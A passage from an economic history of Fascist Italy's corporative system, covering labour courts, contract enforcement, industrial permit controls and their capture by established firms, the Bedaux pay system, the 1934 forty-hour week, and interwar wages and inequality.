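Officials in Turin also made every effort to avoid the labour court, because going there counted as a sign of weakness in the corporative system. *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* adds that some disputes with wider implications went to the national federations and the ministry instead. The "harmony" was therefore partly a result of disputes being handled outside the court.

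Louis Rosenstock-Franck, a French critic whose 1934 book Field drew on, suspected that the cases that did reach the court followed a routine. The employers would demand a very large wage cut, the workers' syndicate would offer a smaller but still substantial one, and the court would settle on a figure close to the syndicate's offer. The result could pass for a victory for labour even though wages had fallen.

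The rice-hoers' case fits this sequence exactly. The seamen's case fits it more loosely, because the court did not impose the full cuts the workers' side had offered. Neither case proves that the parties had arranged the outcome beforehand, since timid officials and a cautious court could have produced the same pattern. Field's explanation requires less coordination. He thought the syndicates probably went to court when a concession was too politically delicate for the workers' officials to make themselves, so it helped to have a judge impose it.

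### Getting employers to pay the agreed wage

In November 1934 an official of one of the workers' confederations admitted to Field that employers often broke contracts and usually went unpunished. The workers' syndicate normally complained to the employers' syndicate. In serious cases it could report the firm to the Corporative Inspectorate, the ministry's inspection service, which could start a criminal prosecution. But the Inspectorate had far too few staff to check firms regularly.

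Breaking a collective contract carried a fine of up to 5,000 lire. Defying an award of the labour court could mean up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10,000 lire. The official said that employers generally escaped by pleading that they did not know the contract's terms. This plea was often plausible, because the associations had negotiated the contracts and many were new.

Most court decisions up to then supported the employers' plea. In December 1934 the Court of Cassation appeared to strengthen it. According to the ministry's bulletin, the court held that a conviction required both "conscious contempt of the law" and a breach of one of the contract's basic rules. The bulletin also reported objections that this would weaken enforcement and leave people unsure which clauses mattered.

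The courts convicted people of breaking collective contracts in 661 cases between 1928 and 1933, and in 771 cases in 1934 alone. The increase may reflect stricter enforcement or the number of new contracts. The detailed lists for 1934 include 762 convicted employers and 269 convicted workers, although these figures do not match the official total of 936 people.

In 1934 a lower court ruled that a worker who accepted less pay than the contract required was as guilty as the employer who paid it. Field expected this to deter workers from reporting underpayment, since they might be confessing to a crime themselves.

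Workers could also sue for what their employer owed them. They first had to notify their syndicate, which tried to settle the matter with the employers' syndicate. They could go to court if that failed or once fifteen days had passed. But a worker who sued risked losing his job. Field suggested to the official that most of these suits seemed to come from people who had already been dismissed. The official immediately replied that all of them did, because with so many people unemployed, nobody with a job would dare to sue.

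Agreements in industry and commerce did protect syndicate officers from dismissal for their union work. Field suggested giving the same protection to any worker who sued, but the official called this "impractical". In Turin, too, most court cases began after the job had ended, and more of them involved office staff than manual workers.

Many dismissed workers won substantial sums, in court or through a settlement, but employers had to pay only when the job ended. Until then, employers could often pay less than the contract required, because their workers could not risk complaining.

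## The corporations as economic regulators: quotas and permits for new plants

The syndicates handled wages and working conditions, while the corporations were meant to deal with other matters in each branch of the economy, such as output, prices and investment.

### What a corporation could decide

The law of 5 February 1934 let corporations make binding rules for the "unitary discipline of production". They could also set professional fees and the prices of consumer goods sold under monopoly. They reviewed economic agreements between syndicates, advised any government body that asked, and tried to settle labour disputes.

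A syndical association had to propose each rule, and Mussolini had to consent. The Central Corporative Committee, a small group of ministers, party men and syndicate heads, then had to approve the text. The rule became binding only when Mussolini published it by decree. He also set the agenda of each meeting.

Earlier legislation had required the consent of every association concerned. The new law dropped this requirement, so a workers' syndicate could no longer block a rule that the employers had proposed.

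Employers welcomed these powers. Benni, the president of Confindustria, had told the National Council of Corporations in 1933 that private initiative alone could no longer prevent economic imbalances. According to Field, Benni wanted the corporations to have real authority to make rules.

The official total of 823 council members was one too high, because the decree for the textile corporation gave a total of 58 members but listed only 57. The correct figure was 822, made up as follows:

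| Members | Number |
|---|---|
| Employers in nineteen corporations | 288 |
| Workers in the same nineteen | 288 |
| Experts, professionals and artists in the same nineteen | 34 |
| Artisans in the same nineteen | 16 |
| Cooperatives in the same nineteen | 13 |
| All non-party members of the other three corporations | 117 |
| Fascist Party, three on each council | 66 |
| Total | 822 |

The three exceptions were the corporations for the professions and arts, for credit and insurance, and for the stage. In credit and insurance, the banks and insurers had 22 seats and their employees had 18.

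Consumers had no seats of their own. Fabbrici, the government commissioner who ran the national association of cooperatives, had suggested in 1933 that consumers' cooperatives could represent them. The National Council did not act on his proposal.

### A year of meetings

Each of the twenty-two councils met for one session of a few days between January 1935 and February 1936. Together they produced seven sets of binding rules, eight economic agreements and about 140 resolutions.

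The seven sets of rules covered sugar-beet growing, doctors' fees, apprenticeship in the clothing industry, clothing work done at home, and three kinds of contract in theatre and cinema. The agreements were just as narrow. Two set sugar prices, and the others dealt with:

- milk for the city of Rome
- the price of marble and its terms of sale
- free gifts in the shoe-polish trade
- dealings between publishers and booksellers
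- a standard contract for authors
- relations between vets and agricultural technicians

The councils did even less than this list suggests. The official records show a council adopting the text in only three of the seven cases: doctors' fees and the two sets of clothing rules. The Central Corporative Committee approved the sugar prices directly, although the law required such agreements to go to the corporation first.

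The councils spent most of their time on resolutions, in which they asked other bodies to act or expressed a view on trade practices. In many of them, they called for Italian products to replace imports. Williamson finds no evidence that the resolutions led directly to action.

One resolution, on fuel alcohol, at least got an official answer. The sugar corporation wanted distillers to make alcohol from beets so that Italy could import less petrol. The Central Corporative Committee approved the plan and gave the industry four years to produce enough for all motor fuel to be one-fifth alcohol.

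Field thought the meetings mattered mainly for the informal understandings that businessmen reached there, much as they would have elsewhere. He could not tell from the records how much influence the workers' delegates had, but most of the subjects discussed were ones that concerned business owners.

### How growers and refiners got their sugar-beet quota

Two producers' organisations had agreed on the central limit of the sugar-beet quota before the corporation met, but *Il Lavoro Fascista* called the quota "the first legislative act of the corporations".

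On 8 March 1935 the National Association of Beet Cultivators and the National Consortium of Sugar Producers signed a convention on contracts for growing beets. The growers' association, the confederation of farm workers and the sugar manufacturers' federation then sent the corporation proposals to restrict the crop. The growers' association and the farm workers' confederation wanted anyone who exceeded the limit to be banned from growing sugar beets the following year.

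The manufacturers also wanted to stop farmers with sugar contracts from growing beets for cattle feed. They said the feed crop was often "only a pretext to cover excessive cultivation", because the beets always ended up at the sugar mills.

The corporation's council met on 30 March and on 1 and 2 April. It passed resolutions on five of the six subjects on its agenda. The ministry's bulletin recorded that "no motion was passed" on the sixth, the regulation of beet growing.

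Mussolini nevertheless submitted a finished set of rules to the Central Corporative Committee on 27 April. The recorded speakers included the ministers of justice, agriculture and finance, the president of the farm workers' confederation, and Pirelli, who headed the association of joint-stock companies. The Committee approved the rules on 30 April, and Mussolini issued them by decree on 3 May. The decree's preamble attributed the rules to the sugar corporation.

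The decree limited each grower to the area set in contracts made under the March convention. At the manufacturers' request, it also banned growers with such contracts from planting beets for cattle feed. The syndicates had to check the fields and deliveries, and offenders faced the penalties for breaking a collective labour contract.

The state had therefore made a private agreement between growers and refiners compulsory. This could stop individual farmers from undermining the limit by planting more. But sugar buyers had no part in the agreement, and the joint body of employers and workers never voted on it.

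### Compulsory cartels and the law on new factories

In manufacturing, the regime went further and controlled who could build or expand a factory. This was the closest it came to setting the pace of investment, and the controls began a year before the corporations existed.

A law of June 1932 provided for compulsory consortia, or cartels, among firms in the same branch. A cartel can keep prices up by holding back output, but the high prices attract new firms that may undercut it. The law of 12 January 1933 let the government protect cartels from this competition by requiring a permit for any new factory or extension.

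The Economic Commission that reviewed these controls after the war, with the help of Anna Del Buttero, linked the two laws in *La disciplina degli impianti industriali in Italia* and described the official case for permits. The state had just paid to rescue banks that had lent heavily to industry, and "prevent, not repress" became a slogan. Supporters said permits would avoid wasted investment, reduce excess capacity and prevent the unemployment that followed when an industry grew too fast.

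Mussolini presented the law as a check on business. According to TIME's *Italy Feeding on Depression*, he said that in any slump some industry always "actually feeds on the crisis". A commission would decide which "exuberant branches" to trim. In a later legal history, Malpassi instead describes the permit rules as a "hand held out" to industrialists. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a rule that stops a firm from expanding also protects its competitors.

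While the government was still drafting the bill, critics warned that rigid controls would freeze industry as it was, let its equipment grow old and hand monopolies to a few large groups. Olivetti of Confindustria told the Chamber that the country had to preserve the spur of competition. He said that cartels that put "the spirit of progress" to sleep ended up harming industry, but that this was not the purpose of the law.

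The first list of industries, in May 1933, included metals, chemicals, cement, paper, glass, silk, rubber and shipbuilding. A decree of April 1937 added many more, including typewriters, sewing machines and cut diamonds.

The ministry also applied the law beyond its wording, requiring permits to move a factory, restart an idle one, or even replace a worn-out machine. It argued that a better machine might double or triple output and so upset the balance the law was protecting.

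In 1939 the corporation for metals and engineering asked a committee to settle general principles on whether to allow technical improvements or new patents in an industry that already had too much capacity, and on how much weight to give jobs. The committee decided instead to judge each of these questions case by case.

The authorities had no fixed principles, so they often gave one company a permit and refused another in the same industry. *La disciplina degli impianti industriali in Italia* attributes this inconsistency partly to political interference and partly to changing criteria, and argues that it did more than anything else to turn people against the system.

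### Permits granted, refused and never used

The ministry published its decisions in the official gazette. The tenth list appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale in December 1934, and the eighty-third in the Gazzetta Ufficiale in April 1940. The post-war inquiry gives these annual totals:

| Year | Applications decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933–34 | 647 | 420 | 65% |
| 1935 | 764 | 489 | 64% |
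| 1936 | 865 | 643 | 74% |
| 1937 | 886 | 760 | 86% |
| 1938 | 1,500 | 1,087 | 72% |
| 1939 | 1,761 | 1,109 | 63% |
| 1940 | 1,142 | 606 | 53% |
| 1941 | 1,164 | 475 | 41% |
| 1942 | 2,418 | 713 | 29% |

The figure for 1935 is doubtful because the inquiry prints a share of 77 per cent, which would fit 589 permits but not 489. The last three years are a separate case because in June 1940 the government halted new plants except for overriding national needs.

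Before the war, the ministry granted about seven in ten applications. A permit did not guarantee that a firm would build a factory, and firms completed only 414 new plants from 1933 to 1940.

*La disciplina degli impianti industriali in Italia* estimates that firms used no more than 16 per cent of their permits for new plants. This figure assumes that half of all permits were for new plants rather than extensions. The paper's own breakdown by size of firm lists far fewer permits for new plants, which would raise the share used to about a third but still leave most of those permits unused.

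The inquiry concluded that firms applied for permits in order to keep competitors out. If a company had a permit for a plant, the ministry was less likely to let a rival build a similar one. The company could then wait for better conditions, or never build at all.

Large firms seem to have left permits for new plants unused most often. Those with more than 100 million lire of capital received 199 permits between 1933 and 1941 but, according to the inquiry, completed only one plant. Small firms, with less than 5 million lire, completed 270.

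These two sets of figures do not match exactly, since medium-sized firms appear to have built slightly more plants than they had permits for. Firms may also have dropped projects because of weak demand or, later, wartime shortages. But the problem was obvious enough at the time that Confindustria set deadlines for its members to start work.

Existing industries also fought newcomers from other branches. Cotton manufacturers persistently opposed artificial fibres, which threatened to take their customers. Makers of artificial fibres got permits more easily if they presented their projects as helping autarky, the regime's policy of relying less on imports.

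Many firms built without permission. The fine was at most 10,000 lire, and the law punished running an unauthorised plant but not installing one. A decision usually took three or four months, so firms often started building while they waited. If the ministry refused, they applied to have the plant legalised, arguing that closing it would put people out of work, and they usually succeeded.

The inspectors rarely discovered illegal plants themselves. They mostly acted on complaints from competitors, so established firms influenced enforcement as well as permits.

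### How advice became the decision

The permit system is a clear example of capture, in which interests use a public power that was meant to regulate them. The capture happened through the way the ministry handled applications.

A firm applied to the local Corporative Inspectorate and had to describe its finances, machinery, raw materials, workforce, planned output and expected markets. The inspectors, already too few to check labour contracts regularly, could not examine these applications quickly.

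The ministry also asked the employers' and workers' organisations for their opinions. Confindustria investigated applications itself through its national trade associations and provincial branches, so firms already in an industry could help judge whether a new competitor was needed. The confederation of industrial workers supported every application, usually without examining its merits, because any new factory might create jobs.

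Until 1937, the applications then went to a committee on which officials from the ministries, the railways and the defence commission held the majority. Confindustria and the workers' confederation were also represented.

A decree of 14 January 1937 gave this advisory role to the corporations, which used smaller committees for the work from 1938. Representatives of the trades concerned outnumbered the officials on these committees. Confindustria's side had already given its opinion during the investigation and could press it again in the committee.

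In law, the committees still only advised the minister. But Williamson explains that the ministry lacked both the staff and the competence to decide for itself, so their advice became binding in effect. Confindustria was well placed in the corporations and could settle many cases in its members' interests. Another 1937 decree gave the corporations an advisory role in price control, with the same result.

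The government's plans for autarky followed a similar pattern. In 1936 and 1937 representatives of the corporations set up eighty committees to draft production targets. In *Between Constraints and Opportunities*, Bertilorenzi, Cerretano and Perugini cite research showing that large firms dominated the drafting, and even supplied and manipulated the statistics. They reject an earlier view that big business had no part in these plans.

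The post-war inquiry judged that the officials' committee had worked better than the corporations, because officials had usually been more objective. It noted that the share of permits granted fell once the corporations took over, from 86 per cent in 1937 to 63 per cent in 1939.

This fall is weak evidence by itself. The list of industries that needed permits grew in 1937 and again in 1939, and applications doubled over the same two years. The officials had also been strict at first, granting only 65 per cent of applications in 1933–34. The inquiry relied more on the opinions of people who knew the system, many of whom had business interests.

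### Why industrialists ended up in control

The dictatorship helped powerful firms. They could appeal to Mussolini, while their opponents had no free press, parliament or unions to turn to. In the late 1920s Ford tried to expand in Italy through an assembly plant or a joint venture. According to *Between Agnelli and Mussolini*, the attempt failed mainly because Fiat opposed it and was backed by Mussolini's nationalist economic policy, although Ford's hesitation also contributed.

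Fiat kept a rival out before the permit law existed, so an established firm with political support did not need permits to do so. But the dictatorship cannot explain why the system got worse after 1937, if the inquiry is right that it did, because Italy was already a dictatorship before then.

Lack of expertise was a more direct cause. Officials who could not estimate demand or check a firm's claims about capacity had to rely on people in the industry. The ministry had also been short of knowledge under the earlier arrangement, but now the trades concerned had a majority on the committee, which made it harder for officials to use whatever independent judgement they had.

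The workers' delegates were too weak to counter the firms that tried to block new competitors. Their confederation favoured new factories, but its routine approval had little influence. Stronger delegates might have argued harder for new jobs, or they might have sided with their employers, since workers in an existing factory could lose their jobs to a new competitor.

Once the state could refuse a new factory, every established firm stood to gain from influencing the decision. Permits that did not expire made this worse, because a firm could obtain one and never build. Even honest and well-informed officials would have had trouble preventing that, since they could not know in advance which applicants intended to build.

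The permit power and the lack of expertise fit the Italian evidence best of the four explanations. Permits made it worthwhile for established firms to block competitors, and the ministry's dependence on industry gave them the means. The new committees of 1938 then increased those firms' influence. The dictatorship and the weakness of the workers' delegates left fewer people who could object.

Researchers could test this by comparing the lists in the official gazette with the membership of the committees, to see whether firms were refused permits more often when a competitor had a seat. The comparison should cover only industries that needed permits both before and after 1938, so that newly added industries do not distort the result.

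Arms factories would help test the effect of expertise. They stayed under an older law, from 1929, and the ministry consulted the Supreme Defence Commission about them. The military was the main customer and could judge how much capacity it needed. If established arms firms had less success in blocking rivals than firms in other industries did, the ministry's ignorance about those industries was probably an important cause of the difference.

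The files might also contain cases in which the workers' confederation argued seriously for an application instead of routinely approving it. If these applications succeeded more often, stronger delegates could have made a difference. The best way to judge the effect of dictatorship would be to compare these permits with industrial permits under elected governments. If established firms captured those as well, democracy alone would not solve the problem.

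Finally, permits with an expiry date would show how much of the harm came from letting firms hold permits indefinitely. Confindustria's deadlines could have provided this test, but then the war made building materials scarce and gave firms an easy excuse for delay.

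## Two bargains over lost work: the Bedaux system and the forty-hour week

The permit system controlled where firms could build and, at times, which machines they could replace, but not how fast people had to work or who lost pay when a factory needed less labour. Those questions came up in two disputes, both decided in the autumn of 1934, which were the closest the Italian system came to bargaining over automation. One was over the Bedaux system, a way of timing workers and paying them by results. The other was over the forty-hour week, which the government hoped would spread the remaining work among more people.

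### How Fiat brought Bedaux to Italy

When Fiat began building its Lingotto works in Turin in 1916, it took Ford's Highland Park plant as a model but did not copy American time study. Foremen still set piece rates, the pay for each finished task, from experience. Musso (2019), in *Work Organization and Industrial Relations in the History of Fiat*, explains that strikes after the war stopped any attempt to change this. Fiat had 800 disputes between October 1919 and March 1920. It began timing work regularly only after the Fascist regime had banned free unions and strikes.

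In 1927 Fiat set up the Italian Bedaux Company to spread the American method. *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* reports that Giovanni Agnelli himself became its president. The first trial was at Villar Perosa, in a ball-bearing factory that Agnelli owned. The plant had special automatic machines, produced on a large scale, and sold about 70 per cent of its output to America. Fiat's own workshops followed in 1929, and about 200 Italian companies eventually adopted the system.

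### What a Bedaux unit paid

A Bedaux unit was the amount of work a person should normally do in one minute, with some time for rest included. Sixty units an hour was therefore the normal pace, and it earned the basic hourly wage in the contract. A worker who went faster earned a premium but kept only 75 per cent of it. The other 25 per cent went to supervisors and to the people who prepared the work, checked it and trained him. Above 60 units, the formula was:

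hourly pay = basic wage × (1 + 0.75 × (units − 60) ÷ 60)

At 72 units an hour, for example, a worker was 20 per cent above normal and earned 15 per cent extra. On an invented basic wage of 3 lire an hour, he took home 3.45 lire and the supervisors and others shared 0.15. The firm paid 3.60 lire for 72 units, or 5 centesimi each, the same as at the normal pace. It could spread the cost of its buildings and machines over more goods, but it saved nothing on wages per unit when a worker sped up. Any saving on wages had to come from how much work the timekeepers required for 60 units.

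The output needed to earn a premium was high. A Ministry of Corporations report of November 1934, which *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* summarises, found that workers in some large plants were producing 35 to 50 units an hour when the timekeepers first measured them. They had to speed up by 20 to 71 per cent to earn any premium. Musso finds that many workers' earnings at first dropped to the minimum hourly wage, a loss of 15 to 30 per cent.

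The people who timed a job therefore strongly influenced what it paid. Under the Bedaux system they worked in a technical office, and foremen lost their power to set rates.

### More output for each lira of wages

At the end of 1930, the Turin industrialists' own newspaper published average results from more than 200 factories. Output had risen by 44 per cent, the wage bill by 20 per cent and individual pay by 12 per cent. On these figures, the wage cost of each unit of output fell by about a sixth.

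If the three averages can be combined, the workforce grew by about 7 per cent and each worker produced about a third more. A factory that could not sell more goods would then have needed about a quarter fewer workers, and many factories were in that position. An official employment index fell from 94.6 in May 1929 to 65.4 in May 1932, according to The Economist's *Cotton Agreement* (1932). The depression would have destroyed many of the lost jobs even without Bedaux, but it also left firms with little use for the extra output.

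The ministry's figures for 1934 showed a similar gap between output and pay. Workers now averaged 65 to 72 units an hour, with peaks of 82 to 84, yet their pay had risen by only 5 to 11 per cent. The ministry calculated that they could have earned up to 200 per cent more at the old piece rates.

It argued that workers could not have been so slow before, so the system must have greatly encouraged better methods and organisation. *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* accepts that better equipment and methods explain much of the increase, but adds that firms also pushed workers' effort to the limit. Neither set of figures separates the two causes, and the first set came from employers who were promoting the system.

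### What the unions objected to

Malusardi, the head of the fascist union in Turin, attacked the Bedaux system throughout 1929. He said it treated people as machines because it assumed they worked at the same pace all day, when they slow down as they tire. He also accused firms of using it as a pretext to cut piecework earnings, and said some workers no longer earned even their normal daily wage. The industrialists called the unionists enemies of anything new. Malusardi answered that he did not object to rationalising production, only to this way of doing it.

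In June 1929 a 45-year-old worker killed himself at Lingotto. The political police attributed his death to "inhuman treatment". They also reported unrest among the workforce, its violent repression, and the dismissal of 800 workers who had rebelled.

The union could not call a strike, so it appealed to the regime's aims. Its newspapers warned that exhausting work endangered "the integrity of the stock", a racial argument that officials could hardly dismiss as socialist. From late 1931 to the end of 1933, the Turin union also demanded the immediate abolition of the Bedaux system. *Il regime fascista a Torino* records that it had almost no success against the industrialists, Bottai or Mussolini.

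### The "abolition" of November 1934

The Central Corporative Committee abolished the Bedaux system in November 1934. In practice, it abolished the 25 per cent share of the premium that went to supervisors and others, so the worker now received all of it. Someone producing 72 units an hour earned 20 per cent above the basic wage instead of 15, which raised their total pay by about 4 per cent. At 65 units, the gain was about 2 per cent.

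Firms kept their timing offices. Fiat's agreement of February 1935, which became the model for other companies, expressly let firms keep the technical and accounting apparatus they used to set piecework values. Local union branches had repeatedly asked for the offices to close and for foremen to set the rates again, while national union leaders had asked for a union check on how the offices calculated them. *La società industriale nel ventennio fascista* reports that neither request was granted.

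Musso calls the abolition "merely formal". That slightly understates the change, since a 2 to 4 per cent gain in pay mattered to a worker in a depression. But the technical office still decided how much work counted as normal, and it could take back the gain by allowing less time for a job.

The unions made more progress against that danger in 1936 and 1937. The national metalworkers' contract of 1936 moved a large part of piecework earnings into basic pay, so less of a worker's income depended on speed. The same contract and a general agreement of 1937 restricted changes to piece rates. If a firm cut the time allowed for a job without changing the conditions of the work, the union could open a dispute. New technical boards were to arbitrate these cases quickly.

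These rules let the union challenge a cut after the firm had made it. But a firm could get around them by altering a job, which gave it grounds to time the job again. The union had no official representatives in the plants until late 1939, so it often depended on a worker to report that a new time was unjustified.

Fiat's own records suggest that the outcome at Lingotto was less harsh than the union claimed. Piecework premiums in the seven main departments averaged about 85 per cent of basic pay in 1930–32 and between 90 and 95 per cent in 1936. Workers could hardly have earned that much if the office had kept cutting times without cause. The simple Bedaux formula at 72 units an hour would not have produced such high premiums either, so Fiat probably used more generous times or a different base. Some foremen unofficially evened out earnings by crediting part of a fast worker's output to slower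 workers.

### Weavers and their extra looms

The cotton industry settled a similar dispute in 1932, again after mills had already changed the work. Since the last collective contract, in 1924, the more enterprising mills had brought in automatic and semi-automatic looms and given each weaver several to tend. Weavers complained that their pay had not kept up with the strain. Employers replied that the old contract took too little account of machine speed and fibre quality, and that its minimum wage was too high now that prices had fallen.

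The two federations reached an agreement only after long meetings under Biagi, an under-secretary at the Ministry of Corporations who had once organised workers. It covered about 250,000 people and dealt with pay for tending several looms. It apparently limited wage cuts to 10 per cent where pay was above the contract rate. The Economist thought the terms on looms reasonable, but wanted a thorough study of what had happened to wages, hours and jobs before judging the system.

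In both industries, workers' officials bargained over the terms of a method that employers had already chosen. They could win back some pay and make later cuts harder, but they had no say in whether a firm adopted the method, how many plants used it or how quickly it spread.

The dictatorship made this easier for employers, but it was not the only reason. Musso, whose history runs well past the fall of fascism, writes that Fiat and its unions had never bargained over technological change and its effects on working conditions. The company made its largest changes during the First World War, in the 1930s, in the mid-1950s and in the early 1980s, each time the workers' movement was weak.

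### Agnelli's version of the shorter week

The first prominent Italian proposal for shorter hours came from an employer. In June 1932 Agnelli suggested absorbing some of the unemployed by cutting hours without cutting pay. *Il regime fascista a Torino* describes the Turin union as outflanked by Agnelli, whom it had been fighting.

*The Crisis and Working Hours* (1999) presents a friendly debate between Agnelli and Einaudi. Agnelli argued that machines were causing unemployment and that shorter hours were needed to counter it. Einaudi denied that technology was the main cause of the crisis. He agreed that shorter hours were the ultimate goal, but thought a general and compulsory reduction would be unstable.

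Paying a 48-hour wage for 40 hours raises the cost of an hour's work by 20 per cent. A country that did this alone would make its exports more expensive, and Musso notes that even Agnelli wanted the change to be international. In September 1932 the governing body of the International Labour Office voted 16 to 7 to put Italy's proposal for a universal forty-hour week on its conference agenda. United Press Association's *Working Hours* reported that the British government and the employers' representatives voted against.

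Two years later Italy went ahead without waiting for other countries. By then the plan no longer included unchanged weekly pay.

### The agreement of October 1934

Confindustria and the confederation of industrial workers signed the main agreement in October 1934. The Economist's *Italy* (1934) names the signatories as Pirelli for the employers and Cianetti for the workers. Both were commissioners, so neither side had elected the man who signed for it. Field sets out the terms in his chapter *Collective Labor Contracts*:

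- The ordinary working week fell from 48 hours to 40 in trades where the national federations agreed that this was technically and economically possible.
- Wages fell in proportion to hours.
- Employers paid 2 per cent of wages into a fund for family allowances and could deduct half of this from the worker. On hours above 40 the levy was 10 per cent, divided in the same way.
- Overtime was to stop, except in exceptional circumstances.
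- The federations were to consider replacing women and children with adult men.

The agreement had the legal status of a collective contract, so once the federations had applied it to a trade, no firm in that trade could lawfully take work from its competitors by keeping the longer week. Musso notes, however, that firms had wide discretion to exempt highly skilled workers.

An example with invented wages shows how workers paid for the new jobs. Five people each earn 96 lire for a 48-hour week, so the firm gets 240 hours of work for 480 lire. When the week falls to 40 hours, it needs six people for the same 240 hours. Each now earns 80 lire, and the wage bill is still 480. The first five each lose 16 lire, and that combined 80 lire pays the sixth. The firm's only new cost is its half of the levy, 4.80 lire a week for all six.

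Field estimated that workers who already had jobs would lose 15.83 per cent of their income on average, after counting what they got back from the employers' contributions. He admitted that such a simple calculation could not be precise. But Cianetti, who spoke for the workers, described the scheme in much the same way. In Time's *Italy* he said that it added no burden for the employer, but conceded that it "does entail a burden on the worker".

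The Central Corporative Committee dealt with the shorter week, family allowances and Bedaux in the same month. For a worker on 72 units an hour, ending the supervisors' share raised hourly pay by about 4 per cent, but the shorter week alone cut weekly earnings by almost 17 per cent. Together, the two changes lowered his weekly earnings by about 13 per cent before any family allowance.

### Who received the allowances

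The two confederations ran the fund together. Cianetti expected it to collect 200 million lire a year and to pay an average of one lira a day for each child. By that estimate, a man whose weekly pay had fallen from 96 lire to 80 would need three children to recover his loss. Field doubted that even large families would get it all back.

Workers paid half of the ordinary levy out of their wages, so the fund partly moved money from single people and small families to large ones. This suited the regime's campaign for more births, and the workers' own newspaper, *Il Lavoro Fascista*, defended the allowances on those grounds.

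The agreement for shops and other commercial firms had no such fund. It required many firms with more than ten staff to shorten the working day by at least two hours or cut the number of working days, unless this was technically impossible. It also required firms to keep no more women than were strictly necessary. The federations could set quotas for women of up to 20 per cent.

Hotels had a much lighter duty. From November 1934 to March 1935, a hotel with more than ten employees had to take on one unemployed person, or two if it had a hundred or more employees. It could also replace any existing employee with someone unemployed, apparently regardless of the usual protections against dismissal.

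### Jobs claimed and jobs found

The authorities announced large numbers of new jobs, but the unemployment figures did not fall at first.

| Date | Workers reported as taken on under the agreements | Registered unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1934 | | 905,114 |
| 24 December 1934 | 128,646 | |
| 2 February 1935 | 206,284 | |
| 28 February 1935 | | 955,533 |
| 31 March 1935 | | 853,189 |

Field took the rise in unemployment up to February as a sign that the scheme worked slowly, and suspected that preparations for the war in Ethiopia explained part of the later fall. But the rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because unemployment normally increased in winter. In every year from 1929 to 1932, it was much higher in January than in June. Without the agreements, the rise might have been larger.

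A British minister told Parliament in February 1935 that it was unclear whether the official job counts included men who had taken over women's jobs, or adults who had replaced young workers (Hansard, 1935). Such replacements could reduce the number of unemployed men without creating any jobs.

Cutting everyone's week from 48 hours to 40 would require a fifth more workers for the same output. But in May 1932, 29.5 per cent of employed Italians were already on short time, and a forty-hour limit freed little or no work from people whose hours had already been cut.

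Some firms also ignored the scheme or had no part in it. The International Labour Office reported that the agreements were believed to cover 99 per cent of industrial firms and workers. But in July 1935 a visitor writing in The Spectator (1935) lodged with building labourers in Rome who left at eight in the morning and returned at about nine at night. They told him the forty-hour week had not yet reached the city. He did find several large firms in Milan that had shortened hours and hired more people, always with drastic pay cuts.

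Mattesini and Quintieri (2006) tested the policy in *Does a reduction in the length of the working week reduce unemployment?*, using monthly data from eight manufacturing sectors between 1929 and 1939. They found support for the view that a shorter standard week can raise employment, provided hourly wages do not rise, so some of the new jobs were probably real. The finding also counts against Agnelli's plan, which would have raised hourly wages by a fifth.

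The state could have used general taxation to replace more of the lost income, so workers need not have borne almost the whole cost. This would not have raised the price of an hour's work, which is what matters to a firm deciding whether to hire.

### What the workers' side could decide

Under the agreements, the federations decided which trades could shorten the week, and the two confederations agreed the scale of family allowances. But the policy itself came from the regime. When *Il Lavoro Fascista* published the agreement for commerce, it said the main lines were "those indicated by the Régime".

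In February 1935 the Fascist Grand Council made the forty-hour week permanent. It also assigned Saturday afternoons to political education and military training, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *Forty-Hour Week* (1935) reported, so workers did not get all of the free time they had paid for. A decree of December 1936 made the forty-hour week law.

The overtime rule came closest to giving workers' officials a say before a firm acted. A firm that wanted overtime had to tell the employers' association at least 24 hours ahead and explain why it could not hire more workers instead. The association then informed the workers' syndicate, and the two could forbid the overtime if they agreed it was unnecessary. If they disagreed, the Corporative Inspectorate decided.

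Under the terms that Field records, a firm had to give a day's notice before asking its staff to stay late. None of those terms required notice of new machines or working methods, even for a system that needed a quarter fewer staff.

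## Wages, inequality and productivity under the system

The shorter week of 1934 cut weekly pay by almost 17 per cent, one of several changes to Italian wages between the wars. Economic historians have since measured pay, profits and output over the whole period. Their figures show fairly clearly who gained, but much less clearly how far the syndicates, contracts and corporations were responsible.

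### The wage cuts and the fall in prices

In the summer of 1926 Mussolini launched the "battle for the lira" to return the currency to 90 lire to the pound, the rate when he took office. A stronger lira made Italian exports more expensive abroad unless costs at home fell, and the government now controlled the unions that negotiated wages.

The fascist unions "proposed" a 10 per cent wage cut in May 1927. Five months later they accepted a further 20 per cent cut imposed by the Fascist Party. Gómez-León and Gabbuti (2025), in *Wars, Depression, and Fascism*, take these figures from a 1975 study by the historian Vera Zamagni. Applied in full, the two cuts reduced a wage of 100 lire to 72. Further general cuts followed in the depression, mainly in late 1930 and around 1934.

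Prices were falling too, so workers' purchasing power fell by less than 28 per cent. The size of the wage cuts followed an official cost-of-living index, and Favero and Gaspari, in *The politics of quantification*, trace Confindustria's part in designing it. Employers therefore had some influence over a figure that helped set their own wage bills. The index also mattered in the labour court, since the Senate committee of 1926 had suggested that judges rely on such an index. Confindustria's involvement does not prove that the index was wrong, but if it exaggerated the fall in prices, it justified deeper cuts, and real wages calculated from it would look higher than they were.

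Zamagni's work on industrial wages already pointed to growing inequality, but it covered only part of the population. Gómez-León and Gabbuti estimated real incomes (adjusted for consumer prices) for almost everyone who worked or owned a business.

| Period | Whose real income rose | Whose real income fell or stagnated |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–22 | Working-class groups, modestly | The richest tenth, whose income fell sharply |
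| 1922–30 | Mainly the richest tenth | The poorest half, whose income fell |
| 1930–39 | The richest 1 per cent, and better-paid employees and self-employed people in industry, transport and commerce | Most other people; professionals and public officials lost pay |

The poorest half lost ground between 1922 and 1930, and slow economic growth cannot explain why. Gabbuti (2022), in *Those Who Were Better Off*, puts average growth at 4 per cent a year from 1922 to 1929, almost twice the rate of Italy's first industrial boom before the First World War.

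### Why lower wages could still cost firms more

Employers did not gain from every wage cut, because the prices of their own goods were also falling. In a hypothetical case, a worker's wage falls from 100 lire to 80 while the cost of living falls by 20 per cent, so he can buy as much as before. But if the price of the goods he makes falls by 35 per cent, goods that sold for 100 lire now sell for 65. Relative to that price, the same work costs his employer 23 per cent more (80 ÷ 65 = 1.23).

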